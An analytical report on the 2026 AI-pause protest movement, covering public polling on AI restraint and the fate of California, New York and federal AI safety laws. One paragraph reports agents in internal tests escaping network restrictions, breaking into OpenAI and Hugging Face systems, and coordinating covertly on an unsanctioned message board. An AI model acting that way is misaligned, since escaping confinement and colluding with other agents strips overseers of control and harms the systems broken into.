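| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI, London | Around 1,000 (Mills); hundreds (Anadolu Agency); 300 (Allan) |
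| December 5, 2026 | Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London | Hundreds (Mills) |

The uncertainty matters because PauseAI UK bases its strategy on growth. Earlier in 2026 it estimated that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months. From 300 people in February, that rate would have produced about 700 by November 21. If Mills's figure is right, the protests grew faster than that, and if Allan's is right, they did not grow at all. Even if the trend held, attendance would take nearly seven years from February 2026 to reach a million. The group has described a march of that size as one way to force a prime minister to open negotiations, and it expects a serious AI accident to bring one about sooner.

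Allan explains the much larger crowd in Edinburgh by noting that most of the marchers there belonged to groups fighting data centers planned for their own areas. He concludes that general anxiety about AI can't yet mobilize large numbers by itself. The walkout of October 20 also drew on several grievances. In San Francisco some signs were about water for data centers, and the Boston organizers planned speeches on jobs, democracy and the environment as well as safety. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that the organizers expected students from seven universities and colleges, including MIT and Harvard. Rallies in 50 places are evidence that Irreplaceable's partners can organize across the country, but the small group outside OpenAI suggests that some were tiny. The two small San Francisco protests were also on working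 days, while the larger marches there and in London were on Saturdays.

### What changed in the autumn

The number of people joining the groups grew quickly in September 2026. Foot reported on September 18 that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. "And then suddenly last week it has all completely changed," Miller said. He thought the group had until then grown steadily as AI became more capable.

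During internal testing in July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models during security tests. No one was hurt in these incidents, but they gave examples to people who had found talk of uncontrollable AI too speculative.

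On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI, his former employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed on as Anthropic's head of alignment stress-testing, responded that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Two days later Leo Gao, a safety researcher with five years at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". Irreplaceable quoted all three on its recruitment page for the walkout.

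Miller dated the change to the week of Coxon's resignation, not to the July break-in, which suggests that warnings from insiders did more than the incidents to bring people in. PauseAI had been giving similar warnings for three years, but people could more easily dismiss a campaigner as uninformed than someone who had just given up a job at Anthropic. Foot reported that some still suspected a marketing stunt. The British government reacted too. Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference on September 15 that ministers needed to "heed the warnings" of those at the forefront of developing the technology. She was referring to the people building AI, not to PauseAI, which was protesting outside Downing Street the same day.

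In September, people inside the laboratories alarmed the public, and the groups gave alarmed people something to join. This complicates Suleyman's picture of a public that presses the laboratories from outside. Few of those who joined then came to a protest. Even if 1,000 people marched on November 21, that is at most 5% of the number who had signed up in September, though many of the people who signed up would have lived far from London. Those who marched seem to have taken the insiders seriously. A 33-year-old named Chris told Anadolu Agency that his fears sounded like science fiction but that many experts shared them, and he called for an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems.

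### Violence and how the groups responded

Two incidents in San Francisco have given the groups reason to distance themselves from violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its offices there after a threat it linked to a former member of Stop AI. Stop AI said that the man had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, that he was no longer part of the group, and that it had alerted the police and the AI companies. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect who had posted on PauseAI's public Discord server, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

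The groups already had rules against violence. PauseAI US tells its volunteers to be nonviolent and to follow the law scrupulously, PauseAI UK calls its commitment to nonviolence absolute, and Pull The Plug describes itself as a non-violent movement. Stop AI's blockades break the law without hurting anyone. PauseAI UK also has a tactical reason for caution. It hopes to attract people who have never protested before, so its organizers use a measured tone. According to Mills, the police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon on December 5.

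### The objection about rivals

A company that stops training while its competitors continue may lose customers, researchers and influence over how the technology develops, without making anyone safer. If cautious developers are the most likely to stop, the lead passes to less cautious ones. Governments face the same problem, which is why Scher and colleagues rejected a halt by one country. When a congressional staffer asked a campaigner whether he wanted China to win, the campaigner replied that stopping alone would be foolish and that the United States and China should negotiate as adversaries did in the Cold War.

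Most of the groups accept this objection to a unilateral halt, and the conditional pause is designed to meet it. A company head who makes the promise doesn't have to stop first, and so gives up very little if sincere in saying that competition is the only reason to continue. Refusing would suggest some other reason, such as doubting the danger or expecting to win, so the demand is a good way to find out what company leaders think.

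It works less well as a way of stopping anything. If all of them made the promise, each could keep training while it waited for the others, without breaking its word. To turn the promises into a pause, someone would have to set a date and say which training runs count. The word "every" also means that a single developer anywhere in the world can release all the rest by refusing to join. The more companies are capable of frontier training, the more likely it is that one will refuse.

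The condition also requires other companies to stop "credibly", so somebody has to be able to check that they have. This is hard because a data center uses much the same chips and power whether a company is training a new model or running an old one for customers. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects on society, said in a statement that Sloan quotes that it would help to build systems with which developers could verify that others had slowed down. It added, "If such systems existed, we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". Until they exist, a company can endorse the conditional pause and reasonably say that nobody has met the condition.

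A treaty like PauseAI's would deal with these gaps by fixing the limits, inspecting data centers and penalizing those who refused. It would also settle who decides when a pause ends, which the conditional promise leaves open. But it needs governments to agree, above all those of the United States and China, and that is much harder to get than a statement from a few executives. Campaigners can reasonably treat the conditional pause as a step toward a treaty. The organizers of the February march in London described public support from company heads as the first step toward binding international regulation. If all the leading American developers had said they would accept a halt that applied to everyone, their lobbyists would find it harder to oppose a law imposing one.

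### How the companies responded

Dada reported that none of the companies commented publicly on the March 2026 march in San Francisco, but some of their leaders have moved toward the protesters' position, at least in words. According to PauseAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said by February that he would support a pause in principle. PauseAI's marchers asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to join him.

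Anthropic was then moving away from the strongest commitment any of the companies had made. Its 2023 policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind their dangers, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and the organizers in San Francisco cited this the next month as a reason to march. The conditional pause is weaker than the abandoned policy in that a company could continue as long as any rival did, but stricter in that it would have to stop once the others did, even if it believed its own safeguards were adequate. The Anthropic Institute's statement, which appeared by July, is close to the protesters' demand, but it describes only what the company expects to do and leaves Anthropic free to decide otherwise.

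Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the clearest endorsement of slowing down, writing on September 12 that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Two days later Altman warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI, without offering to slow down. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing the same week, according to Barmann (2026) in *Tuesday Morning Topline*.

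Street protests are unlikely to have been the main cause of these statements, because the statements came within a week of Coxon's resignation, when no AI protest had drawn more than a few hundred people. Amodei was answering a crisis that began among his own staff. The groups may still have contributed indirectly by giving Coxon's audience a ready-made demand. Amodei's words did not settle the dispute, and the Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* two months later.

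There is better evidence of the groups' influence on a smaller matter. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter in which more than 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may well have contributed, since the change came soon afterwards and closely matched the complaint, but Google could have planned to grant access anyway. Testing before release doesn't slow development unless someone can act on the results.

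The effect of the boycott is harder to judge. QuitGPT's figure of millions counts pledges, including those from people who promised only to use AI tools less. Switching from ChatGPT to a competitor's chatbot may punish OpenAI for a particular decision, but the money still goes to a frontier developer. A boycott of the whole industry would avoid this but ask much more of its supporters, many of whom use AI at work because their employers require it.

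On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. The conditional pause is especially open to this charge because each company's promise depends on what the others do. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let the companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A law ordering all developers to stop would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

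## What polls show about public support for restraint

Protests about AI have drawn hundreds of people, but the view behind them is common in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The poll is stronger evidence than most others on AI because NORC recruits its panel from randomly selected households, not from people who volunteer because they already care about a subject. Its margin of error is 2.9 points, far smaller than the 56-point gap between the two answers.

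The majority included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, but neither party had gained much from it. 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the same poll, also reports that 27% thought the pace was about right and that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI.

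In a CBS News poll published on September 18, most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

### Polls that campaigners cite

The Future of Life Institute published a poll to accompany its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The institute's write-up, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever.

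Respondents to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents promised "enormous benefits" while critics warned of "extreme risks". Most had probably not thought about superhuman AI in these terms before, so their answers are partly a reaction to the text.

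The 64% combines the 30% of respondents who thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the 34% who would accept it after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The second group agrees with the statement's safety condition, but the question did not cover its other condition, public consent.

The institute contrasts the 64% with the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", whom it describes as supporters of the status quo. About 11% more thought that development should go through normal business processes, which also fairly describes what the companies are doing. If both groups count as supporters of the status quo, opponents outnumbered them by four to one instead of thirteen to one.

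Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on which of 16 things AI could already do. Among high scorers, 72% opposed superhuman AI or wanted proof of safety first, compared with 49% of low scorers. Campaigners can use this to argue that people's caution doesn't come from ignorance. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly reflected familiarity with the risks. Among people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, an unusually high 46% supported unrestricted development.

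Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, next asked more than 1,300 likely voters about an actual proposal, the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. The firm released the results on September 9, the day after Coxon's resignation, so most of the interviews must have taken place before the public alarm that followed. The result covers both parts of the bill, so it doesn't distinguish voters who wanted a temporary pause from those who wanted a permanent ban.

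In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of Republicans supported a bill to halt advanced development, which is surprisingly high given that only 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC later that month that AI was developing too fast. The samples differ, since Data for Progress polled likely voters and AP-NORC polled all adults. Some people may also support a bill that sounds sensible without having thought much about its subject. Another explanation, suggested by the CBS result, is that voters who would prefer a slowdown will back a pause if their only alternative is to oppose the bill.

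Bryson Gillette conducted another survey of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 and published it under its own name. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building such AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 64% in the firm's 2025 poll included people who would accept the technology once it was safe, so the lower 2026 figure is not evidence that opposition had fallen.

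### How the wording moves the result

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, asked people in online panels about the pace of AI and let them say they were not sure. The same month, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters to weigh the risk of too little regulation against the risk of losing the lead to China.

| Poll | Respondents | What the question asked | Result |
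|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Blue Rose, March 2026 | 6,594 people | Is AI moving too fast, too slowly or at the right pace, or are you not sure? | 57% too fast, 2% too slowly |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% never, or only once proven safe |
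| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Do you support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Do you support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
| Napolitan, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Which is riskier, limited regulation or strict rules that might let China lead? | 43% limited regulation, 33% strict rules |

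*The questions are paraphrased.*

Whether the first two rows show a rise or a fall depends on how undecided respondents are treated. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was 57% in Blue Rose's March poll and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll, a rise of seven points. But 15% of Blue Rose's respondents chose "not sure", while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three substantive answers. Excluding the undecided would raise the Blue Rose figure to 67% (57 of 85) and make the change a fall of three points.

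The undecided might not have split like everyone else, so if Blue Rose had made them choose, the share answering "too fast" could have been anywhere from 57% to 72%. The AP-NORC result falls within that range, so the two polls can't show whether opinion changed. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an even higher figure, 71%, from an Economist/YouGov poll in May, months before Coxon resigned.

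A question can also include a reason for one of the answers. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, polled 1,022 voters on the proposed ban on state AI laws. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 50% of Republicans opposed the ban and 31% supported it. But 68% of Republicans agreed that Congress should not block state rules on AI and technology because this could roll back protections for children online. Both results come from the same poll, so neither a change in events nor a different sample can explain the 18-point difference.

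A poll that gives both sides' arguments can still bias the answers. When Republicans wanted to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill, Demand Progress (2025), which campaigned against such bans, gave voters a summary of each party's case. The Democratic case included the claim that provisions like the ban were "unpopular", so respondents read what other people supposedly thought before they gave their own opinion.

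Asking people only whether they agree or disagree with a statement causes a different problem, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, cited in a digest by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026), 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advancement, so at least 42% must have held both views. The two views are compatible, but a campaigner for restraint would quote the first result and an AI company the second. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both.

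Researchers can reduce this bias by including a statement that points the other way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI with three statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Two favor a slowdown and the third opposes regulation that would cause one, so the researchers reverse the third score before averaging. Someone who strongly agrees with all three gets 7, 7 and 1, an average of 5 instead of 7. That is still above the neutral score of 4 because only one of the three statements opposes a slowdown. The study's measure of support for banning advanced AI has no reversed statement, so the same person would get the maximum score.

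### What people would give up

Support for AI restraint in polls varies with which of its costs the question mentions. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 poll, 77% thought companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% favored rapid advance, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The other option was to rush and risk mistakes, which few people would choose.

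Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports on a poll of 1,700 registered voters that the group commissioned in September 2025. In that poll, 79% wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, but only 57% wanted more government oversight if it meant slower progress. The mention of slower progress is probably not the only reason for the drop, because in a Gallup poll cited in the same release, 80% wanted the government to prioritize safety even if this slowed development. People seem more willing to slow AI down for safety than for oversight, although oversight is how a government would usually try to make AI safe.

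None of these questions mentioned a downside that respondents would feel themselves. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while fewer called any single listed risk a good reason not to. Support for a pause would probably be lower if pollsters mentioned that a pause might delay a cure.

Opponents of restraint most often cite competition with China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Afterward, 33% preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible. The project calls this a 14% increase, apparently meaning percentage points, which would make the earlier figure 19%. Even then, two-thirds did not choose the fastest option. The poll also found that 74% did not trust the Chinese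 Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, which is a problem for campaigners who want a treaty.

The Napolitan poll is a fairer test because it attaches a risk to both answers. More voters worried about limited regulation than about strict rules that might let China lead, but only by 43% to 33%, with 23% unsure. TIME reported that a large majority of voters were skeptical of racing China "unconstrained by domestic regulations". That wording makes the case against restraint sound extreme, since a person can want to stay ahead of China and still want some rules. The AP-NORC poll let people rate each goal separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

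### How opinion has changed since 2023

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has repeatedly asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Because the question is the same each time, the answers can be compared to measure change. The latest survey, in June 2026, included 3,488 adults. The figures below are from Pew Research Center (2026).

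| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time and the first two open letters appeared. It hardly changed from then until June 2026, despite three years of letters, protests and much more capable models.

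Expectations of particular harms did rise. The share of people who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years grew from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Gallup's surveys with Bentley University found that attitudes improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). Semafor reported that nearly 40% of respondents in the 2026 survey thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. People who were already concerned in 2023 may have become more pessimistic, which Pew's question could not detect.

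Support for slowing AI also predates most of the campaigning. In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 72% of voters wanted to slow down AI development and use, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023). The AI Policy Institute advocates AI regulation, and AI Impacts, a research group, warned readers about its agenda. The same year, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question with a middle option and estimated that 51% supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it. YouGov's own questions on a pause had found 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% opposed. The middle option accounts for only part of this difference, because support was also lower among people who took a side, at 67% in Rethink Priorities' estimate against 72% to 76% in YouGov's polls.

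Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34% across all the countries. These figures do not measure support for a pause, but they suggest that while most Americans favor slowing AI, other countries whose support a treaty would need may not all have a similar majority.

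### Support without salience

Salience, or how much an issue matters to voters, is harder to measure than support. When pollsters ask people to rate an issue's importance, the question brings the issue to mind, and respondents don't have to rank it against others. The eight in ten who told AP-NORC that human control of AI was highly important could have given every other goal on the list the same rating.

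Gallup (2026) asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". It reached 1% in April 2026 and stayed below 0.5% in every other month from January to July. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so fewer than about six of them gave an answer in this category. By comparison, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living.

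Gallup may have counted some people who worry about AI under another category, such as unemployment. But only 1% named unemployment or jobs in July, so the total would be below 2% even if all of them had AI in mind. All these surveys predate Coxon's resignation and the weeks of news coverage that followed, which may have raised the figure.

Few people outside the United States seem likely to name AI as the most important problem either. When Gallup asked a similar question in 107 countries, the economy was the top answer almost everywhere, with a median of 23%, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Work, politics and safety were the next most common answers, each with less than half that share.

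In 2023, many Americans already supported a pause on AI research when asked, but did not worry much about AI. Rethink Priorities estimated that about half of American adults would have supported a pause, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their everyday lives.

Gallup's question has a serious limitation, because people usually name only one or two problems. In July 2026 only 1% named abortion and fewer than 0.5% named guns, yet both issues have decided how some Americans vote for decades. A small group that cares intensely can matter more to a politician than a large majority that doesn't, and a national poll of 1,200 people is a poor way to find such a group.

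### Which findings survive a change of wording

Polls most consistently find that very few people want AI to develop faster. People who thought AI was moving too fast outnumbered those who thought it was moving too slowly by eight to one in the AP-NORC poll and by more than twenty to one in Blue Rose's.

Polls by different organizations, using different wording, also find majorities in favor of more regulation. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, 74% said no, up from 69% a year earlier. A survey described in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation. For *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, Toscano and Bailey (2025) asked 763 voters about proposed legislation to "block states from regulating AI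 for ten years", without giving a reason for or against it, and opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one.

General feelings about AI vary much more from poll to poll. In March 2026, 44% of Blue Rose's respondents were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic. Two months later, in the Economist/YouGov poll, 25% were optimistic about AI's effects on society and 51% were pessimistic. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in two months, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions.

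Support for a halt is less certain than support for rules. In every poll that asked directly about a pause or a ban on superintelligence, more people favored one than opposed it. But the margin depends on the alternatives offered, and CBS found that most people preferred slowing down to stopping. People who want regulation also disagree about what kind. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, regulating advanced AI "like pharmaceuticals" and regulating it "like software" were both among the three most popular approaches. A drug company must prove a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while most software needs no approval.

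## Which demands have become binding law

By December 2026, no law in the United States required a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, but California and New York had passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents.

### California's veto and the milder law that followed

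California came close to a stricter law in 2024 with State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a hundred times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

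The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the youth group Encode Justice were among the bill's official sponsors, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

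Newsom convened a group of AI researchers to advise on a replacement, and Wiener built their recommendations into Senate Bill 53. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not ban the release of risky models. City & State (2025) reported that the bill passed only after significant changes that AI developers had wanted.

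SB 53 gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, because a company violates the law if it breaks its own published framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the law's top tier, that is 0.2% of revenue.

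In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), one sets criteria for designating independent organizations that can assess AI models, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires frontier developers to give the auditors access. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them for creating a California-only regime.

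On September 18, ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Newsom revisited parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He did not impose them, but *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) gave officials until November 16 to advise on whether a kill switch was feasible, whether verifiers should work inside the laboratories, and whether companies should have to report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents.

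The order's preamble is unusually direct evidence of public pressure. Newsom notes there that recent incidents had led "many Americans" and some company leaders to call for the industry to pace its development. The incidents and the industry's own warnings may have moved him more than the public did, and he also had an electoral motive. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes his order as one of several AI proposals that potential presidential candidates rushed out that month.

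### How New York's RAISE Act lost its limits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, in June 2025. Their original bill would have protected whistleblowers and required large developers to hire outside auditors, but neither provision reached the final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The version the legislature passed still had one real limit, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of harm.

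In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterward. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole text with a near copy of SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing a person familiar with the talks, reported that her version left out a ban on unreasonably risky releases, a requirement for detailed safety standards that reasonably reduced the risk, and a duty to report security incidents.

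Legislators won back part of this. The final law requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, but the ban on risky releases did not return. Maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the result closely tracks California's law. Enforcement does not begin until January 2027, so the RAISE Act was not yet binding law in December 2026.

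In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. In both states, a majority of legislators voted to keep dangerous models off the market, and a governor whom the industry had lobbied removed the limit.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

Opponents of unregulated AI won their clearest national victory on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The vote created no new regulation. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban in the bill, which the House passed in May by a single vote. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban for the Senate so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they enforced AI laws. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep it.

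The 99 votes to remove the ban overstate how much senators disliked it, because a few votes decided the outcome and most senators gave up nothing by joining the majority. Two days before the vote, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had criticized the ban, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists. She abandoned the deal the next day after child-safety advocates and others objected that the exceptions were too weak. Without her, the ban's supporters expected to lose, and nearly all of them, Cruz included, voted to remove it.

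State officials had campaigned hard against the proposed ban on state AI laws, which would have taken away their own powers. Forty attorneys general from both parties, more than 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors signed letters opposing it. The Republican governors could reach Republican senators in a way that PauseAI could not. Parents' groups, unions and conservative activists such as Steve Bannon also opposed the ban. Voters opposed it by three to one in Toscano and Bailey's poll, but most people had probably never heard of it, since it was a clause in a budget bill of about a thousand pages.

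The public therefore contributed to the victory, but mostly indirectly. Worry about children gave Blackburn a reason to back out, and state officials who answer to voters knew they could safely oppose the ban. But without the governors and attorneys general, the same public opinion might easily have been ignored. The vote supports the modest claim that public pressure helps, especially when officials share the demand.

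Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating similar language for the annual defense bill. That attempt also failed, and on December 11 Trump issued an executive order instead.

The executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. It also threatens to withhold federal money from states with laws the administration dislikes. Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI and defied voters in both parties. "Neutered" is too strong, because a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Hochul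 signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule. The threat may still have discouraged other states from passing laws of their own.

### What Congress did after the September alarm

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a blueprint for AI legislation, but by August no federal framework had left committee, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). Members had introduced plenty of bills, many of them on particular misuses of AI. For example, one bill in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) would prohibit fraudulent impersonation.

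Coxon's resignation and the public alarm that followed gave supporters of a federal law their best opening yet. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described the main proposals a week later. A House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would make large developers publish safety frameworks, much as California does. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted a kill switch in powerful models and authority for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy was preparing his own kill switch bill, but senators expected none of the Senate's AI safety bills to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

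The Obernolte–Trahan bill could have reduced protection for some people, because it would also have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that when the draft appeared in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed letting any weak federal standard preempt state laws.

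Republican leaders were not persuaded that Congress should act. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 15 that the companies could "self-regulate" and that America would lose its edge over China if it halted development. Trump called the issue a "hoax". In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would gain support. Several senators said that AI regulation had hardly come up at that day's Republican lunch.

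Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window to legislate before the midterms "essentially shut". By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

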